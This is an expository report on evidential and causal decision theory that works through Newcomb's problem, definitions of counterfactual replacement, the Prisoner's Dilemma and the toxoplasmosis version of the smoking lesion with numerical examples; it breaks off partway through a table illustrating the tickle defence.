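# Conditioning on observed facts and counterfactual replacement in decisions with predictors

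## Expected utility, predictors and two ways of supposing an act

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. The standard method scores each option by multiplying how much the agent wants each possible result by the probability of that result, then adding up the products. The agent must assign these probabilities on the supposition that it takes the option, and it can suppose this in two ways. In *conditioning*, it discards the possibilities that conflict with the act and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to one. In *counterfactual replacement*, it sets the act to another value and keeps the probabilities of everything that does not depend on the act.

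In most everyday choices, both ways of supposing an act lead to the same option. They can lead to different options when a predictor, someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice, has set the payoffs based on that forecast. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which philosophers have debated since 1969.

### Expected utility and conditional probability

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through her choice with the numbers below. Utility measures how much she wants an outcome, and the probabilities are her confidence in passing or failing, given whether she studies.

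| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility −8, probability 0.1 |
| Don't study | utility 5, probability 0.2 | utility −2, probability 0.8 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

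The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who wrongly concludes that she may as well not study, because she will either pass or fail and studying is wasted effort in both cases. Not studying does have the higher utility in each column of the table (5 against 1, −2 against −8). Decision theorists say that one act *dominates* another when it does better in every case. But the student's argument fails because her chance of passing depends on what she does, rising from 0.2 to 0.9 if she studies.

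Those two figures are *conditional* probabilities. To see what this means, suppose the student's teacher does not know whether she will study and thinks it as likely as not. Out of 100 such students, 50 study and 45 of those pass, while 50 do not study and 10 of those pass. The probability that she both studies and passes, called the *joint* probability, is therefore 0.45. Dividing it by the probability of studying gives 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, the conditional probability of passing given studying. In general, the conditional probability of S given A is the joint probability of S and A divided by the probability of A, provided the probability of A is not zero.

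Now the results come out, and the teacher learns that the student passed. He discards the 45 cases in which she fails. Of the 55 that remain, 45 are cases in which she studied, so his confidence that she studied goes from 0.5 to 45/55, or about 0.82. *Bayes' rule* does the same sum without the headcount:

P(study | pass) = P(pass | study) × P(study) / P(pass) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The exam came after the studying and did not cause it, but learning about the exam still changed what the teacher ought to believe about the studying. Conditional probability reflects evidence, and an event can be evidence about what came before it as readily as about what comes after.

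### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it three years later from a friend of Newcomb's, and in 1969 he published the first discussion of it, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside. Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except the forecast, and nobody touches the contents again before the choice.

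| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy and required only "enormous confidence" in it. Later writers usually pick a number, such as the 95 percent in the textbook chapter. This report uses p = 0.99.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take both. So p = 0.99 means that the opaque box is full for 99 percent of one-boxers and empty for 99 percent of two-boxers. An overall success rate of 99 percent would be a much weaker condition. If 99 of every 100 people take one box, a predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right 99 percent of the time, but every two-boxer gets $1,001,000. The puzzle disappears because this predictor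 can't tell the two groups apart.

A few more stipulations rule out ways of avoiding the problem. In Neal's version, the agent cares only about the money, values each extra dollar equally, and has no later round of the game to consider. Nozick also stipulated that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects the agent to leave the choice to chance.

People disagree about Newcomb's problem almost as soon as they hear it. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave his *Scientific American* column over to Nozick's report on readers' attempts to solve it. Among the writers of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Another 13 thought the set-up was impossible or inconsistent, five suggested some form of cheating, and four said that such a predictor could not exist. These readers chose to write in, so the proportions are weak evidence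 of what other people think. Professionals have not settled the question either, and Neal, writing in August 2026, still finds no consensus.

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking one by $1,000 in each column, much as not studying seemed to dominate studying in the exam example. The student's argument failed because her act influenced whether she passed. The argument for taking both boxes doesn't have this flaw, because whether the opaque box is full is a *state*, a feature of the world that the act does not cause. But the act does carry information about the state. Somebody who learns that the agent took one box should be nearly certain that the opaque box was full.

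### Learning of an act and replacing it

One event often gives information about another without influencing it, even when no predictor is involved. The Stanford entry uses the example of a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the coin lands heads either 80 percent of the time or 20 percent of the time, with both equally likely. Before any toss, the chance of heads on the second toss is 0.5. Someone who sees the first toss land heads should now give 0.8 to the bias towards heads, which raises the chance of heads on the second toss to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If somebody instead places the coin on the table heads up, this reveals nothing about the bias, so the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 0.5.

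An act can also be evidence about a past fact that it does not affect. In the text that Gardner printed, Nozick imagines a person who does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also inclines those who have it towards scholarship. The person is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer graduate school. If he conditions on becoming a scholar, he grows more confident that he has the gene and will die young. If he counterfactually replaces one career with the other, the probability that either man is his father stays the same, because his career choice cannot change his parentage. Nozick thought it absurd to choose baseball because it would be better evidence about his father. The example does not settle whether the same verdict applies to the boxes, and Nozick himself warned against settling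 a hard case merely by pointing to an easy one that resembles it.

English has two kinds of "if" that come close to marking the difference. The usual illustration is a pair of sentences about the killing of President Kennedy, quoted here as Khoo (2015), in *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals*, gives them:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have.

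Nearly everyone accepts the sentence with "didn't", which grammarians call *indicative*. Kennedy was certainly shot, so if Oswald didn't shoot him, someone else did. The listener is conditioning, which means keeping the known fact and revising the story of how it came about. The sentence with "hadn't" is *subjunctive*, and the listener evaluates it by replacement, imagining Dallas in 1963 without Oswald's shot, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged and working out what would happen next. Assuming that Oswald acted alone, nobody would have shot Kennedy, so the sentence is false.

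Writers generally credit the pair to the philosopher Ernest Adams, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, his 1970 examples were different, though they show the same contrast. Adams considered "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" justified, but not "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy is alive today".

Grammar is only a rough guide to this distinction. Khoo complains that it is often unclear what the difference between the two classes amounts to, and subjunctive sentences do not by themselves settle which facts stay fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) borrows an example from W. V. Quine. If Caesar had been in charge in the Korean War, we can say that he would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether the conversation is about his ruthlessness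 or his weaponry. The same ambiguity arises in Newcomb's problem. "If she had taken one box, the predictor would have seen it coming" is good English, but it changes the past to fit the act. A definition of replacement therefore has to state which facts stay the same. Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that decision theory should use subjunctive conditionals. He read them as replacement requires, so that the probability that the predictor forecast one-boxing is the same whichever act the agent supposes, because the act does not cause the prediction.

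Two theories of rational choice are based on these suppositions. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest value by conditioning. *Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, describes an agent that imagines hearing that it has made each choice in turn, works out what it would then believe about the world, and picks the choice that would be the best news. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest value by replacement. The agent imagines changing the act but nothing before it, then works out the consequences. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981, first published in 1978) used *V* for the value by conditioning and *U* for the value by replacement. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT takes one box, while an agent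 who follows CDT takes both.

For the student, the two theories would normally agree, on the assumption that studying raises her chance of passing by causing her to know more. If part of the gap between 0.9 and 0.2 arose because diligent people both study more and pass more easily anyway, conditioning would count the whole gap as an effect of studying, while replacement would count only the part that studying produces. The two methods can therefore disagree without a predictor, though a predictor makes the disagreement large and hard to overlook.

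### Acts, observations and rules

An agent can condition on or replace an observation as well as an act. Suppose that the student first sits a mock exam and receives a slip of paper that reads "fail". If she conditions on this observation, she should think worse of her preparation, since badly prepared students get such slips more often. She can also ask what would follow if the slip read "pass" but everything before its printing were unchanged. Her preparation would then be the same, and only the effects of the slip would differ, such as whether she spends the weekend studying. An unreliable calculator raises the same choice with more at stake, since one can take its display as evidence or imagine it showing something else.

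She might also have decided beforehand to study after a "fail" and rest after a "pass". A rule like this, which assigns an act to each observation the agent might make, is a *policy*. Conditioning on the policy means learning that she is the sort of person who follows it, which may be evidence about how organised she is in general. Replacing the policy means giving her another one while keeping fixed the probabilities of everything that does not depend on it. Unlike replacing an act, this can change what she would have done after the slip she did not receive, as well as what she does after the one she received.

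Without a predictor, the extra reach rarely matters, because nothing in the student's life depends on what she would have done with a different slip. But a predictor may have examined what an agent would do in other circumstances. If the agent replaces only the physical act of reaching for the boxes, the forecast stays the same because it was made earlier. Some theories, which Arbital calls logical decision theories, make the replacement further back. They say an agent should decide as though it were choosing the output of its own decision algorithm, which affects both the predictor's forecast and the agent's act. If the output changes from "both boxes" to "one box", the forecast changes too, so the opaque box is very probably full. An agent that reasons this way takes one box, even though it is replacing its algorithm's output rather than conditioning on its act.

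## The two formulas and the exact point at which they disagree

Causal decision theorists usually replace the act alone and leave the forecast and the contents of the box as they were. Their formula differs from the formula for conditioning in a single term. Write *a* for an act, *s* for a state, and u(a,s) for the utility of doing *a* when *s* holds. Then:

V(a) = Σ P(s|a) × u(a,s)

U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a,s)

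Σ means "add up over all the states". The utilities are the same in both lines. An agent who conditions weights each utility by the probability of the state given the act, while an agent who replaces the act uses the state's unconditional probability.

The line for U holds only when the act does not cause the state. In the exam example, studying helps to cause a pass, so the student needs the probability that she would pass if she were to study, rather than the plain probability of passing. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* writes this kind of probability as P(s//a) and notes that there is no simple way to work it out from the agent's confidence in *s*, in *a* and in their logical combinations. Decision theorists have therefore proposed several definitions of it.

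### Three definitions of replacement

Gibbard and Harper used counterfactual conditionals, such as "if I were to take one box, the opaque box would be full". They weight each utility by the probability that the conditional is true:

U(a) = Σ P(if I did a, s would hold) × u(a,s)

Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, explains how they apply the formula to Newcomb's problem. They count a state as causally independent of the choice between two acts when it would hold under either act or under neither. The contents of the opaque box seem to be independent in this sense, since the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. So "it would be full if I took one box" and "it would be full if I took both" are either both true or both false. The two statements therefore have the same probability, P(full), and the formula reduces to the short one above.

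This definition assumes a definite fact about what each act would lead to. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow gives an example where there is no such fact. A bet costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads, so the buyer loses either $99 or $100. If nothing settles how the coin would land, then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false. Each has probability zero, so the formula gives the bet a value of zero, the same as keeping the money.

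David Lewis's version, from 1981, copes with the coin. His agent spreads its probabilities over *dependency hypotheses*. Each of these is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now. Writing *k* for such a hypothesis, the formula is:

U(a) = Σ P(k) × V(a and k)

A dependency hypothesis may include chances. If the agent is sure that the coin would have an even chance of landing heads, the bet is worth −$99.50 and the agent turns it down. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses, "full whichever I take" and "empty whichever I take", with probabilities P(full) and P(empty).

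Lewis's formula also covers acts that cause the state. Suppose the student gives probability 0.2 to "I would pass either way", 0.7 to "I would pass only if I studied" and 0.1 to "I would fail either way". Her chance of passing is then 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't, so studying has value 0.1 and not studying has value −0.6, the same values that conditioning gave. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used nearly the same formula, but his hypotheses describe the factors outside the agent's influence, because he wanted to rely as little as possible on unanalysed "would" sentences.

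The computer scientist Judea Pearl starts from a diagram of causes. Every variable in the diagram has its own factor, the probability of that variable given its direct causes, and multiplying all the factors gives the probability of a complete situation. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, draw such a diagram for problems like Newcomb's. A hidden state influences both the agent's act and what the agent receives. (The contents of a box don't push anybody's hand, so the hidden state has to include the traits that the predictor examined.) The probability of a state together with an act is then:

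P(s and a) = P(s) × P(a|s)

Pearl's *do-operator*, written do(a), sets the act to *a* and deletes the factor P(a|s), which describes how the act normally comes about, leaving P(s). An agent who conditions keeps the factor and so uses P(s|a), which by Bayes' rule equals P(s) × P(a|s) / P(a). V and U differ only in whether they keep P(a|s).

### When the definitions agree

Another method, *imaging*, makes the definitions easier to compare. A *world* is a complete way things might be, and each world has a probability. To image on an act, an agent moves the probability of each world where it does something else to the nearest world where it does the act. To condition on the act, the agent instead divides that probability among all the worlds where it does the act, in proportion to their existing probabilities. The philosophers Howard Sobel and James Joyce built their versions of causal decision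 theory on imaging.

Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, proves that imaging and the do-operator give the same probabilities if worlds with the same past count as equally near, and if equally near worlds share the incoming weight in proportion to their earlier weights. Gallow proves corresponding results for the philosophers' versions. Gibbard and Harper's formula equals Lewis's when there is always a definite fact about which outcome each act would bring and an outcome settles everything the agent cares about. Imaging equals Lewis's formula when the weights move according to the chances that the act would produce and the agent has no inside information about how those chances will turn out.

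Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this too ecumenical and writing a paper against it in 1982. Armendt also thought the versions were similar in spirit but differed in philosophically important ways. *The faulty signal problem* (Listwa 2018) presents a case that separates Lewis's formula from Sobel's. Listwa blames the conditional probabilities in Lewis's V(a and k), which he thinks still treat the agent as a maker of evidence. These differences don't affect Newcomb's problem in its usual form, where every version uses P(full) for both acts.

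Dorst disputes even that, arguing that a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time must also be right in nearly all the nearby worlds where the agent faces the choice. The nearest world in which she takes one box is then a world where the predictor forecast that she would, so "if she took one box, the box would be full" is true, and so is "if she took both, it would be empty". If the predictor is right in every nearby world, Gibbard and Harper's own formula therefore recommends taking one box. Dorst points out that such conditionals can hold without any causation, as in "if I went to the zoo today, then a year ago I was a year away from going to the zoo", so he doesn't conclude that taking one box causes it to be full.

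His argument is much weaker against a definition that states which facts are held fixed than against one that relies on ordinary English. *Two-boxing is irrational* opposes causal decision theory but grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate the reading they need, and Gallow notes that Skyrms stipulated his. Here, U(a) always has the stipulated meaning, which holds the contents of the box fixed.

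### Newcomb's problem on four worlds

Suppose *p* is 0.99, as before, and the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both. There are four possible worlds. The worlds where the agent takes one box have half the total weight, and the opaque box is full in 99 percent of that half, so the world where the agent takes one box and it is full has weight 0.495. The other three weights are calculated the same way.

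| World | Weight at the start | Condition on one box | Image on one box | Condition on both boxes | Image on both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, takes one | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Full, takes both | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Empty, takes one | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, takes both | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Expected winnings | | $990,000 | $500,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

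To condition on taking one box, the agent removes the two worlds in which it takes both. The remaining two worlds have probabilities 0.495 and 0.005, which sum to 0.5, so it divides each by 0.5 and gets 0.99 and 0.01. The expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The same steps for taking both boxes give 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

To image on taking one box, the agent moves the weight of each two-boxing world to the one-boxing world with the same contents. The 0.005 from "full, takes both" goes to "full, takes one", and the 0.495 from "empty, takes both" goes to "empty, takes one", so each one-boxing world now weighs 0.5. The expected winnings from taking one box are $500,000. Moving the weights the other way gives 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 for taking both.

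Pearl's formula gives the same weights. It applies do(a) by dividing the weight of each world containing the act by P(a|s), the probability of the act in that world's state. For taking one box, the results are 0.495 / 0.99 = 0.5 and 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. Conditioning instead divides both weights by the overall probability of the act.

The two formulas may be easier to picture with a population of agents. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) treats the probabilities as describing a population and contrasts two averages, and the same contrast applies to the boxes. Of 1,000 people, 495 take one box and find it full, five take one and find it empty, five take both with the opaque box full, and 495 take both with it empty. V(one box) is the average winnings of the 500 people who take one box. U(one box) is what all 1,000 people would average if the 500 who take both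 boxes took one instead and the contents of every box stayed the same. Half of the opaque boxes are full, so this average is $500,000.

Unlike the averages for V, those for U depend on the mix of people. If the agent begins 90 percent confident that it will take one box, P(full) rises to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. The values by replacement (U) become $892,000 for taking one box and $893,000 for taking both, while the values by conditioning (V) stay at $990,000 and $11,000.

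### The difference formula

Since the utilities are the same in both formulas, subtracting U from V leaves only the difference between the weights:

V(a) − U(a) = Σ [P(s|a) − P(s)] × u(a,s)

The bracket measures how far news of the act moves the probability of the state. In the four-world example, news of taking one box raises the probability of a full box from 0.5 to 0.99 and lowers that of an empty one from 0.5 to 0.01. So for one box:

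(0.99 − 0.5) × 1,000,000 + (0.01 − 0.5) × 0 = 490,000

This matches 990,000 − 500,000. For both boxes:

(0.01 − 0.5) × 1,001,000 + (0.99 − 0.5) × 1,000 = −490,490 + 490 = −490,000

This matches 11,000 − 501,000. Conditioning makes taking one box look $490,000 better than replacement does, and taking both look $490,000 worse.

The brackets for any act add up to zero, because P(s|a) and P(s) each sum to one over the states. With only two states the formula therefore becomes a product:

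V(a) − U(a) = [P(full|a) − P(full)] × [u(a,full) − u(a,empty)]

The product is zero if either factor is zero. The first factor is zero when the act carries no information about the box. It can also be zero when the agent already knows enough about the prediction or about itself. The second factor is zero when the agent's payoff doesn't depend on the state, so a perfect predictor who writes each forecast on a slip of paper and pays nobody creates no disagreement between the formulas. With more than two states, positive and negative terms can also cancel out.

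If the act causes the state, P(s//a) replaces P(s) in the bracket. The bracket then measures only the part of the link between act and state that causation does not explain, such as the part due to diligence in the exam example.

### From a difference in value to a reversal of ranking

V and U can assign different values to the acts and still rank them in the same order, as they would if switching from U to V added the same amount to both values or subtracted the same amount from both. In the four-world example, U is $1,000 higher for taking both boxes than for taking one. V is $490,000 higher than U for taking one box and $490,000 lower than U for taking both. This $980,000 change is larger than the $1,000 lead, so the order reverses, and taking one box comes out ahead by $979,000.

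A less accurate predictor produces a smaller swing. At an accuracy of *p*, the values by conditioning are:

V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking one box has the higher value when p × 1,000,000 is more than (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Collecting the terms in p gives 2p × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005.

| Accuracy p | V(one box) | V(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|
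| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5003 | $500,300 | $500,700 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.501 | $501,000 | $500,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

With an even prior over the acts, U is $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both in every row. At an accuracy of 0.5, the act carries no information about the prediction, so V equals U. Between 0.5 and 0.5005, the two formulas give the acts different values but both recommend taking both boxes. Above 0.5005, they recommend different acts. The prior over the acts does not affect this threshold, because the only probabilities V uses are those of the state given each act.

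The threshold is so low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. With T dollars in the transparent box and a possible M dollars in the opaque one, the threshold is 1/2 + T/(2M). Putting $100,000 in the transparent box raises the threshold to 0.55. If T is at least M, no accuracy is high enough. Everitt and colleagues conclude that when the stakes are high, a predictor hardly needs to beat chance to create a problem of this kind. They mention employers who try to judge whether staff are trustworthy and parents who guess at their children's intentions. It is less clear how often such guesses create a real conflict, since that also depends on whether the act tells the agent anything new.

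The Prisoner's Dilemma has a higher threshold. Two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. In the textbook chapter's version, if both confess each gets five years, and if both stay silent each gets one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets eight years. Each prisoner expects the other to make the same choice with probability 0.8. Counting years in prison as negative utility, conditioning gives:

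V(confess) = 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4

V(stay silent) = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4

So V is higher for silence, while U is higher for confessing, because the act doesn't cause the other prisoner's choice and confessing means fewer years in prison whatever the other does. If the probability of a match is only 0.6, V is −3 for confessing and −3.8 for silence, so both formulas rank confessing higher, even though each prisoner's act is still evidence about the other's. V's ranking changes at a probability of two-thirds, which is much further from chance than 0.5005.

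### Which terms cancel

One can compare two options without working out any term that adds the same amount to both. In Newcomb's problem this shortcut is valid for U and invalid for V. Writing out U for the two acts gives:

U(one box) = P(full) × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = P(full) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

The extra $1,000 in the lower line isn't multiplied by a probability because the agent gets it whether the box is full or empty. The term P(full) × 1,000,000 appears in both lines, so it cancels, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for any value of P(full). An agent who replaces the act can therefore decide without estimating P(full).

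For V the lines look similar:

V(one box) = P(full | one box) × 1,000,000

V(both boxes) = P(full | both boxes) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

But when the weights are P(s|a), the million has a different probability under each act. At an accuracy of 0.99, its terms come to $990,000 for one-boxing and $10,000 for two-boxing, so cancelling them would discard a difference of $980,000 and keep one of $1,000. Anyone who argues "the million is there or it isn't, so leave it out" is assuming that its probability is the same for both acts. That assumption holds for P(s) but not for P(s|a), so the argument cannot persuade anyone who thinks P(s|a) is the right weight.

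The cancellation under U is exact only if every extra dollar is worth the same to the agent. Dorst assigns utilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101 to winnings of nothing, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. The extra thousand is therefore worth 10 to an agent who finds the opaque box empty but only 1 to an agent who has won a million. Under U, taking both boxes then leads by P(full) × 1 + P(empty) × 10. This lead depends on the probability that the opaque box is full, but it is always between 1 and 10, so the agent can choose without knowing that probability. The lead for confessing in the Prisoner's Dilemma also varies but is always positive, at three years if the other prisoner confesses and one year if not.

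### Where each formula breaks down

Calculating P(s|a) requires dividing by P(a), so V(a) is undefined when the agent is certain that it will not do *a*. If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, and the predictor is still 99 percent accurate, the two worlds in which it takes only one box have probability zero. Conditioning on one-boxing then means dividing zero by zero, so the agent can't use V to compare one-boxing with two-boxing.

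Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every available action some positive probability. They acknowledge that this requirement doesn't quite fit their set-up, because the agent follows a fixed rule and yet has to be unsure what it will do. Gallow adopts the convention that any number divided by zero is zero. This simplifies his proofs, but it would be a poor guide to choice, because an act that the agent had ruled out would score zero however good or bad its results, and would rank above every alternative with a negative value.

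Imaging still works for an agent who is sure of taking both boxes. It moves a probability of 0.01 from "full, takes both" to "full, takes one" and 0.99 from "empty, takes both" to "empty, takes one", which gives values of $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. This works because each world has exactly one nearest counterpart and the rules of the game fix the payoff there. If several counterparts were equally near and all had zero probability, Pearl's rule of dividing probability among them in proportion to their prior probabilities would fail too, and his formula would divide by a P(a|s) of zero. Lewis's formula has the same problem because V(a and k) is itself a conditional expectation. The short formula for U avoids this problem only when u(a,s) is specified directly.

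Imaging also gives an odd result when the predictor is perfect. With *p* equal to 1, "full, takes both" starts with a probability of 0. If the agent thinks both acts equally likely, imaging on taking both boxes moves a probability of 0.5 to that world. The expected winnings are then $501,000, and all but $500 of that comes from a world the agent is certain will not occur. Under conditioning, that world keeps a probability of 0, so the expected winnings from taking both boxes are $1,000.

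V can be calculated from the four weights and the payoffs alone. U also depends on what causes what, and Everitt and colleagues stress that the do-operator has no meaning until someone has specified a causal diagram. Suppose the four weights stay the same, but instead of a predictor, a machine fills or empties the opaque box just after the agent chooses, making a mistake one time in a hundred. The act now causes the state, so the factors are P(a) and P(s|a), and do(a) deletes P(a) and leaves P(s|a) in place. U is then $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same as V. U therefore recommends one box here and both boxes in the predictor case, even though the probabilities are the same, because the direction of causation differs.

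Theorists disagree about where this causal information should come from. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, objects to nearest worlds because judgements of similarity may vary from person to person, and prefers models of how the variables affect one another. The model must still be correct, and the act must be specific enough for the model to apply. Pearl's 2017 paper illustrates this with a traveller who dislikes the restaurant where a taxi left him and wishes he had asked for either of the other two in town. Drivers take 80 percent of their passengers to the first restaurant, the one he disliked, and 10 percent to each of the others, so an even chance between the other two looks reasonable. The same percentages would arise if one driver in ten took everybody to the third restaurant and the rest used only the first and second. In that case, if he ruled out the first, nine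 drivers in ten would take him to the second. Telling the two accounts apart requires a model of the drivers.

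## What the agent already knows about the prediction or about itself

By the time an agent chooses, it usually knows more than the rules of the game. It may have seen inside the opaque box, heard how the predictor works or noticed which way it is leaning. It can use such facts in both formulas. Write *h* for the history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed before the act. Then:

V(a) = Σ P(s|h, a) × u(a,s)

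U(a) = Σ P(s|h) × u(a,s)

Both methods start from the same updated beliefs, but V also treats the act as evidence. Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that acts and observes repeatedly (Proposition 10). The methods differ only in the belief about the hidden state, which is P(s|h, a) for V and P(s|h) for U. Once the history settles the state, the act provides no further evidence about it, so V equals U.

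The history must make the state almost certain before V changes its recommendation. Suppose the agent glimpses the inside of the opaque box through a crack and seems to see the money, and such glimpses are right 99 times in 100, whatever the agent then does. With *p* = 0.99 and an even prior over the acts, P(full|h) is 0.99, so U is $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for both. V treats the act as further evidence, separate from the glimpse. Taking one box is also evidence that the box is full, which raises the probability to 0.9999. Taking both is equally strong evidence that it is empty, which offsets the glimpse and leaves the probability at 0.5. V is therefore about $999,900 for one box and $501,000 for both. V would favour one box until the agent was roughly 99,000 times as likely to seem to see money in a full box as in an empty one.

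Agreement also depends on what the modeller counts as part of the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that one can rewrite any model so that it has a single hidden state and leaves everything else to chance, without changing the probability of anything the agent could observe. V stays the same because it uses only those probabilities. U can change, and it now equals V, because the act can't be evidence about a state that is already certain. They consider how to decide which uncertainties belong in the hidden state an open question.

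### Looking into the opaque box

In a variant called Newcomb with looking, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box is equally likely to contain the million or nothing. Looking is free, and deciding to look is no evidence about what the box contains.

After looking, both formulas favour taking both boxes. An agent that sees the million compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and one that sees an empty box compares $1,000 with nothing. (If the predictor put the million there only because it foresaw one-boxing at the sight of it, the problem is the one that *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) calls Transparent Newcomb.) Everitt and colleagues calculate what each plan is worth before the agent decides whether to look:

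| Plan | V, conditioning on one act at a time | V, conditioning on the whole plan | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

An agent that follows EDT can foresee that it will take both boxes if it looks, because taking one box is evidence of the million only while the agent doesn't know what the box contains. If it looks, it will find the million half the time, so it expects 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. If it doesn't look, it will take one box and expects $990,000. It therefore refuses a free look and would pay up to $489,000 to avoid one. An agent that follows CDT expects $501,000 either way, so it doesn't care whether it looks.

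*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook that the exam example comes from, includes an exercise on this in which the demon who filled the boxes threatens to reveal their contents unless the agent pays £100,000. EDT recommends paying. The textbook traces the observation to Skyrms in 1982.

If an agent conditions on its whole plan at once, the plan to look and then take one box has an expected payoff of $990,000, the same as not looking. But the agent couldn't carry out that plan, because once it had seen the contents, taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more. Everitt and colleagues rule the plan out because they allow only plans that the agent would still endorse at each later step.

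### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

An agent can also learn about the state by observing itself. The standard example goes back to the 1950s, when tobacco companies suggested that smoking does not cause cancer and that a genetic disposition causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the decision problem philosophers call the *smoking lesion*, an agent who believes this has to decide whether to smoke.

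Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite, because everybody now knows that smoking does cause cancer. In their *toxoplasmosis problem*, a parasite attracts its hosts to cats and also makes them ill. The agent is holding a kitten. Petting it adds 1 to the agent's utility and the parasite subtracts 10. Half the population has the parasite, and 80 percent of infected people pet the kitten, against 20 percent of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, someone who pets the kitten has the parasite with probability 0.8, and someone who doesn't has it with probability 0.2. So:

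V(pet) = 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

V(don't pet) = 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

U(pet) = 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4

U(don't pet) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5

V recommends leaving the kitten alone, although petting it can't give anybody the parasite. Many philosophers who hesitate over Newcomb's problem find this example easier. *Egan and Agents* discusses a version by the philosopher Huw Price, in which a chocolate lover learns that chocolate doesn't cause his migraines and that the early stage of a migraine makes him eat chocolate. The paper assumes that anyone without training in decision theory would tell him to eat the chocolate.

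Defenders of EDT reply that this calculation leaves out something the agent knows. The parasite makes people pet kittens by making them want to, and an agent can usually tell what it wants. This reply is called the *tickle defence*, after the noticeable "tickle" that the hidden cause would produce. Invented counts for 1,200 people, which match the percentages above, show how it works.

| | Infected, pets | Infected, doesn't pet | Healthy, pets | Healthy, doesn't pet |
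|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels drawn to the kitten | 475 | 25 | 95 | 5 |
| Doesn't feel drawn | 5 | 95 | 25 | 475 |

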